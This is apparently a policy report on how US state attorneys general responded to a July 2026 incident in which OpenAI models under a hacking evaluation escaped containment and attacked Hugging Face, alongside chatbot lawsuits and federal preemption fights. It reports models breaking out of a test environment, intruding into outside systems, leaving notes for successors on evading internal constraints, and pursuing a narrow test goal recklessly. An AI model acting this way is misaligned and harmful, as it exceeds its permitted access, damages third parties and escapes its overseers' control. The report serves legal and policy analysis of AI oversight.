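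- Iowa wants OpenAI to suspend new tests of advanced models until third parties have verified that its safeguards are adequate.

Some of the suits also seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). There is no agreed method for showing this, so such an order could amount to a ban.

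Under Idaho's reporting request, OpenAI would have to report every escape, even one that injured nobody. This would fill the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face hack exposed.

The same suits also contain ordinary consumer-protection demands. Iowa wants refunds for consumers, penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, deletion of residents' data, and age checks before OpenAI collects sensitive information. Nebraska seeks $50,000 per violation of its design code and emphasizes age checks, parental controls and limits on harmful features. Idaho's penalty would be $5,000 per violation.

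The testing orders will be harder to win than the age checks. Consumer protection law generally covers what a company offers or tells its customers, and OpenAI had not offered its experimental models to anyone in Idaho or Iowa. The states can argue that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT customers about how carefully it works, but the natural remedy for a false statement is to correct it. A judge would have to decide that only safer testing would remedy the deception. A state judge might also hesitate to control a company's experiments in California.

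OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This position serves OpenAI's interests, but it is also a fair objection on safety grounds, because an order against OpenAI would leave every other developer free to test its models as before.

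### How much of the work carries over

The best evidence available on this question is the difference between Florida's complaint in June and the suits in October, which had the same defendant and relied mainly on the same type of law. Florida already knew about the broken computing pledge and the rushed tests in June, but it requested no specific order about either. By October, Idaho and Iowa were asking for outsiders to verify OpenAI's safeguards. The hack is the obvious explanation for the change. Without it, years of work on chatbots might never have led to such requests.

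But the earlier work probably made the response faster, because an office that had never looked at OpenAI would have needed longer to find a legal theory and people to argue it. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird joined both of the 2025 letters about chatbots. In August 2026 she led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers about the hack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Ten weeks later she sued over both chatbots and the hack at once.

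The chatbot cases could also set useful precedents before a catastrophe occurs. A ruling that false claims about safety testing are deceptive would apply to claims about containing a model as well as claims about protecting teenagers. It would be most useful against companies that sell to the public and advertise their caution, and much less useful against a developer that keeps its most dangerous models for internal use and says little about them.

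Settlement may be a bigger obstacle than the law. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI could offer something similar. It had already introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that month, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media has said some of its protections do not work as intended. Improving them would give attorneys general a result that parents can see, and would burden OpenAI far less than suspending its tests of new models. Penalties also add up mostly through violations that affect users, so consumer claims are likely to dominate any negotiation over money.

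An attorney general who cared about frontier safety could use that money as leverage. Requests to suspend testing are the most likely to be dropped in a settlement, because they would slow OpenAI relative to its competitors. Incident reports and outside checks on containment would burden the company much less, and it might accept them in exchange for a smaller payment. Nebraska Attorney General Mike Hilgers, who said the US "must win the race for artificial intelligence" when he announced his suit, might also find them easier to support than a pause.

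The suits do take up scarce staff, but private lawyers reduce the burden. Keller Postman is outside counsel for Florida (Keller Postman, *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and the eight other states can divide the work of their shared counsel. A chatbot case is therefore less likely to directly displace a frontier case. However, outside firms often work for a share of what the state recovers, which would give them a reason to favor damages over incident reports that bring in no money. Safety groups could help by drafting precise reporting and testing terms for the attorneys general to take into settlement talks. Florida's complaint shows the need for such terms, since it describes OpenAI's safety failures in detail but leaves the judge to work out what adequate testing would be.

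## The Hugging Face hack: Republican attorneys general take up loss of control

Idaho and Iowa's requests for safer testing arose from a July 2026 incident, unrelated to chatbots, in which OpenAI models under test escaped onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of the company admitting the incident, and Alabama issued a subpoena later in August. In November, Arizona opened a criminal investigation over a related fear that AI agents had got into banks.

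### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, broke in, and took them from its database, with the prototype driving most of the attack.

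According to OpenAI's later technical report, its models reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before it knew whose AI was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. The attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's models had also used accounts on four other online services.

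OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. It contacted Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity by the models on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

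The known damage was modest. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data. But the models did something OpenAI never intended, and OpenAI failed to prevent it and took days to notice. People who worry about loss of control have long described this kind of failure. The hack also gives attorneys general an unusually clear starting point for a frontier AI case, because it has a named victim, exact dates and an admission from OpenAI.

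### The letter of August 3

Thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird wrote to Sam Altman. Her 14 co-signatories were the attorneys general of Texas, Florida, Alabama, Arkansas, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Missouri, Indiana, Nebraska, Kansas, Utah, Idaho, Montana and Pennsylvania. All 15 were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

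The full letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, makes three demands:

- OpenAI must preserve 11 categories of records. They cover the hack, the prototype, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, its rules for safe testing, and any concerns or recommendations about additional safeguards. One category concerns a Reuters report that a model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints.
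- OpenAI must make sure that no employee suffers for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities.
- OpenAI must stop evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking, "unless and until" it shows that it can run them in a controlled and responsible way.

The attorneys general described "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" and warned that the harm might be irreparable, but they did not identify any resident of those states whom the hack had injured. They argued that OpenAI had failed to check that its test environment was isolated, had not known that its models were loose, and had ignored warnings. "The AI weaponized itself, which is extremely scary," Bird said in the Iowa Attorney General's announcement. Before their own constituents are hurt, attorneys general seldom argue that a developer cannot control its technology.

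Other signatories described the danger in more familiar terms. In his office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday spoke of protecting families, consumers and critical infrastructure. The announcement also wrongly says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model. The mistake matters legally because consumer protection law fits a product on sale much better than a prototype in a laboratory.

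Bird's office presented the letter as a demand for transparency, but the letter only requires OpenAI to keep its records, not to hand them over. That demand carries a real legal threat, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence that it should have saved for a lawsuit. The other two demands carry no such threat. Three weeks later, a spokesperson for Alabama's attorney general could not confirm whether OpenAI had agreed to the coalition's demands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US state probes OpenAI over rogue AI hack* (2026).

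The demand to stop testing also poses a problem for frontier safety. Developers run these evaluations to find out whether a model could help criminals attack a hospital or a power grid, and OpenAI says it uses the results to design safeguards. A company that stopped testing but kept building models would know less about how dangerous they were. But a hacking test in a poorly contained environment can cause the harm it is meant to measure. The attorneys general handled this reasonably well by asking for a pause that OpenAI could end. However, they did not say what proof would satisfy them, and Idaho and Iowa did not ask for independent verification until October.

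### Alabama's consumer protection theory

On August 20, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall's office issued OpenAI a 14-page subpoena with 16 requests, with responses due on September 14. Hürriyet Daily News describes the inquiry as the first known state investigation into whether an AI system's attack on another company can violate consumer protection law.

Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and poses a continuing risk to the state's citizens (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Since Hugging Face is a business and the attack was not a sale, he needs to link the hack to consumers in Alabama, and there are two plausible ways to do so.

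First, Marshall could argue, much as eight other states did in October, that OpenAI deceived its ChatGPT customers in Alabama about how safely it tests its models.

The second is that the careless testing was itself an unfair business practice, regardless of what OpenAI told anyone. A model that can break into Hugging Face can presumably break into companies that hold Alabamians' personal data, and those people cannot protect themselves. Marshall's public remarks are closer to this argument. He called the hack an "AI lab leak," and *Alabama AG warns Americans' 'worst fears' about AI are true* (Yaffee, 2026) reports his concern that many Alabamians are vulnerable to data breaches.

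Both arguments have serious weaknesses. The press release calls the hack a "massive" data breach, but neither company has reported that the models took any Alabamian's data. Nobody in Alabama had bought the prototype or relied on it. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers or residents. The request about losses covers harm to "any person," anywhere. OpenAI could use this to argue that the matter is not Alabama's to investigate.

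The requests also fit the deception argument poorly. A deception case needs a misleading statement, but the Alabama Attorney General's Office's subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), contains no request specifically for OpenAI's advertising or for what it told customers about its testing.

But an investigator does not have to prove a case before asking questions, and the subpoena is a very good way to get information about loss of control. Marshall's office asked for records of any other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a computer system without authorization, with no limit on dates. It also asked for everything on the prototype, the notes that models left for their successors, and any complaint that oversight of testing was missing. California's SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report most of this, because the hack fell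 below its reporting threshold. Alabama could therefore use a general consumer statute to ask for more than California's frontier AI law requires developers to report.

Alabama has asked OpenAI to name every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test, and this request could backfire. The names would tell investigators whom to interview, and The Next Web reads the request together with the August letter's protection for whistleblowers. But OpenAI would have to compile the list. An engineer who raised a worry in private might not want a manager to give their name to a state prosecutor, and colleagues who saw that happen might keep quiet next time. Marshall could get much of the same evidence by inviting employees to contact his office confidentially.

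Four days after the deadline, Marshall's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said OpenAI had not turned over everything the state wanted. "In Alabama, we call that CYA," she said, slang for protecting oneself from blame, as Knowles reported in *Katherine Robertson* (2026). Her complaint suggests that the state received some material, but the contents are not public. If OpenAI keeps withholding the rest, Marshall would probably have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a judge would then consider the subpoena's thin connection to Alabama.

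### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI made its most urgent changes before any of these officials wrote to it. By July 21 it had imposed stricter controls on its research systems, which somewhat slowed its work. By July 28 it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It had also promised the technical report that it published in late August, so little of the credit for the report belongs to the letter or the subpoena.

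The states may have had more influence on a later change. On September 16, two days after Alabama's deadline, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing rogue behavior by its models and promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain." This promise would cover many incidents that SB 53 leaves out. But OpenAI was also under pressure from California, Delaware and the press, and the timing alone is not enough to tell whose pressure mattered. The promise is also voluntary, although an attorney general could treat breaking it as deception.

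### Arizona's criminal investigation

On November 18, Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents," according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). Mayes said her office was examining whether someone was committing ongoing violations of Arizona law. Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI over the July attacks.

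Very little of this is established. Mayes declined to name the other companies. She said her office had been in contact with Arizona banks but would not identify them or describe their responses. Her reported remarks do not show whether an agent got into a bank's systems, whose agent it was, or whether it took anything. OpenAI's July statement about Hugging Face does not mention any bank.

Banks have a separate worry about AI agents. Reuters had reported in October that major US banks were blocking outside agents from working inside customers' accounts. A customer may have authorized such an agent, so investigators would need to distinguish it from one that broke in.

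A crime usually requires a guilty state of mind, and Arizona cannot prosecute a model, so the state would have to prove what people at OpenAI knew or intended. Mayes has not named a statute, but the state's computer tampering law is the obvious one to use. Most of its offenses require a person to act knowingly or with intent to defraud. OpenAI could answer that nobody there told a model to enter a bank or knew that one had.

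The tampering law also covers someone who recklessly disrupts a computer service. Under Arizona law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it. Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent, but the offense might not cover an agent that broke into a bank's network without disrupting anything.

Recklessness becomes easier to prove with each incident. Before July, a developer could plausibly say it had not expected a model under test to attack a stranger's systems, but every frontier developer has since learned that this can happen. If a company ran similar tests without better containment and its model then disrupted a bank, the company would find it hard to claim that its managers were unaware of the risk.

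The threat of prosecution could make executives take containment more seriously than the threat of a fine would. It could also make companies more secretive. OpenAI disclosed the July hack voluntarily, but its lawyers might advise against disclosing future incidents if prosecutors could use the disclosures as evidence. The investigation has produced no public findings or charges so far.

### Why the Republicans moved so fast

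The 15 attorneys general responded to the hack in 13 days, but no attorney general has taken public action on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, which the Midas Project made in February. Party rivalry, home-state politics and concern about loss of control could each explain some of the difference.

Party affiliation probably explains why these attorneys general worked together, since they already had a network for joint letters, but not why they cared about the hack. The main evidence for party rivalry is that every signatory was a Republican. Bird's coalition also shared its letter with Fox News, and Republican attorneys general had written to Altman in May with questions about OpenAI's nonprofit status, as Fox Business notes. But attacking OpenAI was not an obvious way to hurt Democrats. President Trump's White House was due to host AI companies the next day to discuss a framework from his June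 executive order. Democratic attorneys general in California, Delaware and Arizona also went after OpenAI, and 26 attorneys general have appealed to Congress for frontier safety rules.

Home-state politics also explains some of the language. Marshall spoke of Alabamians' data and Sunday of Pennsylvania's families, and several of the attorneys general's offices were on the ballot that November. OpenAI was also a convenient target because it is based in California and few of its employees vote in Iowa or Alabama. Even so, Marshall said states should balance consumer protection with innovation and American competitiveness, so he evidently saw some political risk in looking hostile to AI.

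The contents of the letter and the subpoena are the best evidence of real concern about loss of control. An official who only wanted a headline about data breaches would not have needed to ask about notes that models leave for their successors, or about staff who thought oversight was missing. Several signatories also took further action. Six of them sued OpenAI in October, and Florida, which was already suing, asked a judge in September to halt the development of new models.

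But the August letter went only to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, so officials worried mainly about loss of control had good reason to write to them too. The Hugging Face attack was the most serious, which partly justifies singling out OpenAI, but a more likely explanation is that many offices were already investigating the company. A coalition of attorneys general had subpoenaed it in June about the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (Mealha, 2026).

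The attorneys general therefore seem to have acted quickly because the attack was well documented and hit a company they already distrusted. Concern about loss of control shaped what they then asked for. That concern was probably sincere, but it had not been enough to make them act in February, when there was a written complaint but no victim.

### The small part played by safety groups

There is no public sign that safety groups helped write the letter or the subpoena. The attorneys general cited news reports, OpenAI and Hugging Face, and named no advocacy group. Someone may have briefed their staff privately, but the documents do not read as if a specialist drafted them. A specialist would probably have raised the problem of stopping useful tests, and might have suggested what should count as proof of safe containment.

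Two safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI to assess the models' behavior in the hack and to publish their findings independently. Their assessment could help a state lawyer who lacks the expertise to question OpenAI's account, although both groups depended on the company for access.

People who talked to journalists gave the attorneys general the most useful help. Reuters had reported on the notes about escaping OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Four people familiar with the company's training practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. The attorneys general quoted all of this to show that OpenAI had been warned, and Alabama based one of its 16 requests on the report about the notes.

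## The appeal to Congress for frontier safety rules, and the fight to keep state powers

In August 2026 the Republican attorneys general raised their concerns about the Hugging Face hack with OpenAI. In a letter to Congress dated September 23, a mostly Democratic group of 26 attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, asked for federal rules on the most advanced AI systems. They also opposed preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because several federal proposals would take away state powers over frontier AI.

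### The letter of September 23

The signatories came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) identifies one Republican among them, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. Oklahoma is the only state that signed both this letter and the August letter to OpenAI.

The attorneys general relied mainly on the hack, but they described an industry-wide problem, writing that Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese laboratory had since reported similar incidents. They also accused OpenAI of playing down its own incident. The company first described a few agents going "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal." Outside researchers then found that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together on more complex projects as early as May, weeks before the June alert that on-call staff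 set aside. According to the letter, OpenAI did not admit that its agents had taken over a German wiki until journalists reported it.

The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for reaching a goal and penalize failed attempts. Models trained this way may take reckless measures to finish a task, and the industry has known this for years, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). This explanation is simplified, since developers can also penalize recklessness when they notice it. But it traces the problem to how companies build models, which implies that better security on one test environment would not be enough.

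The attorneys general wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security," according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026). The agents had attacked an AI platform and a wiki, so this is a warning about what similar agents might do next. The warning is reasonable, because an agent that uses stolen passwords to enter one company's systems could try the same at a bank or a power company. Kris Mayes of Arizona, whose state signed the letter, opened her criminal investigation into AI agents and banks eight weeks later.

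The letter also warned of human extinction, quoting Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger had written, "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Solving alignment here means ensuring that AI far more capable than people pursues the goals its developers intend.

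The Illinois announcement lists five things that the attorneys general want in any federal law:

- Experts in model safety should lead federal oversight of safety tests and standards, using consistent performance benchmarks.
- The government should lead the response to AI incidents and publish its findings.
- Companies should have experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization."
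- Countries should cooperate to pace the development of AI and prevent harmful superintelligence.
- Congress should leave state laws in place and give state officials full authority to enforce the federal rules.

Connecticut Daily Intel adds a request for safeguards against anticompetitive behavior.

These requests are closer to what safety advocates want than anything in the August letter. The Republicans had not said who should judge whether OpenAI could run its hacking tests responsibly, which federal experts could do. The request about safety leaders would hold every developer to a rule like the one that California and Delaware, which both signed the appeal, obtained from OpenAI in 2025. Government-led investigations would cover escapes that fall below SB 53's reporting threshold.

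The requests are also general. The announcement doesn't specify a federal agency, a company size or a test that models must pass, so Congress could satisfy several of the requests with a weak law. A letter to Congress also doesn't bind any company. James took a more practical step the week before, when she urged AI workers to report unsafe conduct through her office's whistleblower portal. The portal gives employees a way to reach the attorney general that New York's frontier law does not provide.

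### What had changed since November 2025

James had led a similar coalition ten months earlier, with the attorneys general of North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire. Congress was then considering a ban on state AI laws as part of its annual defense bill. On November 25, 2025, 36 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to reject the ban, warning of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025).

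The attorneys general mostly described harms that people had already experienced. They wrote about scams, "delusional generative AI outputs," and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways," as quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) summary of the letter lists the kinds of state law at stake, such as laws on explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls. The list includes no frontier safety law, although California had enacted one, SB 53, two months earlier.

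Four days before the joint letter, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had made the frontier argument in a letter of his own. It defended the state's new rules as a guard against "AI-induced catastrophic harms" and said that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). But when he announced the joint letter, he spoke of deepfake scams, self-harm and chatbots that engage in sexual roleplay with children, according to the California Attorney General's *Bonta Sounds Alarm*. The 36 officials probably found it easier to agree on these visible harms than on catastrophic ones.

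By September 2026, the attorneys general had gone from asking Congress not to interfere to asking it to act immediately. The most likely reason is the Hugging Face hack, which gave them a documented loss of control to cite. By then, three states also had frontier laws to defend.

But the coalition was smaller and much less bipartisan. Eleven states with Republican attorneys general signed in 2025 but not in 2026, while Colorado, Oklahoma and Virginia signed only in 2026. Six of the 11 (Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Utah) had signed the August letter to OpenAI, and Idaho and Kansas sued the company in October, so their absence doesn't show that they were unconcerned about rogue AI. They may have disliked asking Washington for regulation, or joining Democrats who blamed a Republican president. Connecticut's William Tong called President Trump "worse than useless"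 when announcing the letter to Congress.

More attorneys general still sign appeals to Congress about child safety than about frontier AI safety. In November 2026, NAAG announced that 45 state and territory attorneys general had pressed Congress to protect children online, 19 more than had asked for frontier safety rules.

### What preemption would do to each power

The effect of preemption depends on whether Congress replaces the state laws it removes. The proposals that attorneys general fought in 2025 would mostly have removed state laws without replacing them. One was a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that addressed AI, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Another was a provision in the defense bill, which Congress left out of the final law, according to the National Law Review. Either proposal could have stopped California's attorney general from enforcing SB 53 without providing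 a federal rule to enforce instead.

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an exchange. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state law. According to LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, Trahan wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. The two representatives released a draft, the Great American AI Act, in June and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

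The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, laws that protect minors, and rules for businesses and people who use AI.

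| Power | Likely effect of the July bill | What a company could still contest |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Their rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports would fall | Whether SB 53's whistleblower protections survive, since the clause does not list them |
| Consumer protection law | It would survive as general law | Whether a court may order outside checks or incident reports as a remedy |
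| Public nuisance | It would survive as general law | The same question about remedies |
| Supervision of charities | It would survive as general law | Probably little |
| Criminal law | It would survive as general law | Probably little |
| Laws protecting children | They would survive by name | Probably little |

The uncertainty about remedies could affect Idaho's consumer protection suit against OpenAI, which asks a court to require independent verification and incident reports. OpenAI could argue that such an order would impose obligations that Congress had barred states from imposing. Idaho would answer that the court was only correcting a violation of a general law. If judges accepted OpenAI's argument, attorneys general could still bring their cases but could not obtain the orders most useful against loss of control. California would probably also lose the ability to sue under its Unfair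 Competition Law over a breach of SB 53.

In return, the bill would give attorneys general powers that most of them now lack. Any of them could opt in to receive developers' reports and enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only California can collect them. Under the federal bill, an attorney general in Alabama who opted in could read audit reports and sue over a skipped safety test without connecting the test to a consumer.

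The federal rules would be stronger than SB 53 in other ways too. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not avoid enforcement by promising little. The summary from Trahan's office lists loss of control as a reportable incident without SB 53's condition that it cause death or injury. If the bill's full definition is equally broad, a developer would have to report an escape like the one in July. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organization to assess their safeguards continually, with access to unredacted records. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development or use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

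The stricter duties would apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. This test would catch heavily funded laboratories better than SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, but a laboratory with no product to sell would still be exempt.

### Where the federal effort stands

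As of early December 2026, no federal statute has displaced the three state frontier laws. The Trump administration has instead tried to limit state AI laws through executive action. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on December 11, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and deny some broadband funding to states that have them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could affect laws like SB 53.

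Advisers also had to draft a law to preempt state rules that conflict with the president's policy. The order requires the draft to exempt child safety laws but lists no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. An attorney general who worked only on chatbots and children would have had much less to fear from such a law.

Another clause could restrain attorneys general without preempting state law. Under it, federal agencies may consider giving certain grants only to states that agree not to enforce AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. A governor who wanted a grant might sign the agreement over the objections of an independently elected attorney general. A court might then have to decide whether the governor had the authority to make that promise.

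The Justice Department and xAI both challenged Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems in court. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure for a weaker law, but the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was already asking the legislature to revise the 2024 law before the executive order. The dispute therefore set no precedent and is only limited evidence of what a federal lawsuit can achieve.

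In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Judges would make the final decision, and the preemption theory seems better suited to laws about what a model may output than to laws about reporting a model's escape. A court that read the theory broadly could still limit some state consumer protection cases.

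Congress will probably decide more than the agencies. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first. Its sponsors can introduce it again, and Trahan has already changed her position on state law. On November 19 she proposed "floor preemption," which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but keep stricter ones in force. Bonta had asked for the same thing a year earlier.

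A federal floor would create its own disputes over which law is stricter. For example, New York has a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents but weaker protection for whistleblowers. A company might also argue that two sets of audits make it less safe because the same staff would have to handle both. Obernolte wants a single national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations," according to his office. Trump, whose order calls for a law that forbids conflicting state rules, could veto a bill with a floor. If that leads to a stalemate, the states would keep their powers, but there would be no federal frontier rules.

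### State power and concern about catastrophe

The attorneys general may have been mostly protecting their own offices. They had opposed preemption in 2025 to protect state laws on scams and rent, so opposing it again is weak evidence that they were concerned about catastrophic risk. They also emphasized state power when they announced the September letter. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) mentions preemption and state enforcement directly under the headline. Oregon's Dan Rayfield asked for federal standards "without tying the hands of states that are ready to act" (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*).

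The rest of the letter is harder to explain as an effort to protect state powers. A federal testing authority, public investigations and international limits on the pace of AI would give a state attorney general no new cases or money. Federal experts might even take over work that state offices could have claimed. If the attorneys general had wanted only to keep their powers, they could have sent the 2025 letter again and would probably have kept more Republican signatures.

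Colorado's position shows how the two motives can mix. In a separate letter about the 2025 proposal, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*, Weiser said that Congress could properly preempt state regulation if it passed a robust federal law and let state attorneys general enforce it. This was a real concession, but the power given up would mainly have been the state legislature's, since his own office would have kept its role. Colorado nevertheless signed the September letter demanding no preemption at all. Between the two letters, the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's law, which may have made the state less willing to trust Washington.

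Attorneys general have a good reply to the charge of self-interest: they cannot police catastrophic risk with powers they have lost. But the reply is weaker for the powers they are known to have used. Alabama's subpoena and the October lawsuits rely on general consumer law, which the July bill would preserve, and no attorney general has publicly enforced a frontier statute. The loss would come later, when Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and if California adopts the baseline standards that Governor Newsom proposed in November. Under those rules, an attorney general could learn of a dangerous practice before anyone was hurt, which seldom happens under general consumer law.

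The harder question is whether to reject a strong federal law because it preempts state ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), on the June draft, argues that shared enforcement would provide a single standard without making the federal government "a single point of failure." The draft's preemption would also have expired after three years. But the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace all three frontier laws. A safety group said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

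For catastrophic risk alone, the July bill might well be better than the present arrangement, because it would let every attorney general enforce frontier rules instead of only three. The main risk is that the federal official who writes the bill's minimum requirements could make them weak. Attorneys general would then be enforcing a weak standard nationwide, and no state could set a better one. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would avoid most of that danger, so the attorneys general were right to ask for one. But if they insisted on it even when the only alternative was no federal law, they would be putting state authority ahead of the protections they told Congress were urgent.

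## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over loss of control

California signed the September appeal to Congress, but Attorney General Rob Bonta also acted without waiting for a response. His office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack that month, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, 2026, and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Other states had added loss of control to lawsuits that were mostly about chatbots, but Bonta's complaint is entirely about loss of control, which makes it the clearest test yet of whether ordinary state law covers how a developer tests its most capable models.

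### From investigation to lawsuit

The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry obeys California law. The subpoena demanded more detail about the security and risks of OpenAI's models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta said at the time that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, both during testing and after release.

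While the state investigated, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. On the day of the subpoena, it said it had notified 100 outside organizations. It sent these notices when a model had bypassed an organization's security controls, may have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. Government websites in Australia and the United States were among those affected.

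The company had also announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25. The pause ended on October 1, the day after the subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Bonta can use this short pause to argue that OpenAI's voluntary measures don't last, although six days may have been enough to fix a specific fault.

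Bonta sued less than seven weeks after the subpoena, with which he alleges OpenAI "failed to substantially comply." He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena and waited for the documents before suing. Because he sued first, he had to write the complaint with limited evidence, but his office can now obtain documents and sworn testimony through discovery. One obvious witness is the dismissed safety researcher who, Duball reports, had been OpenAI's contact with the outside groups METR and Redwood Research during the review of the hack.

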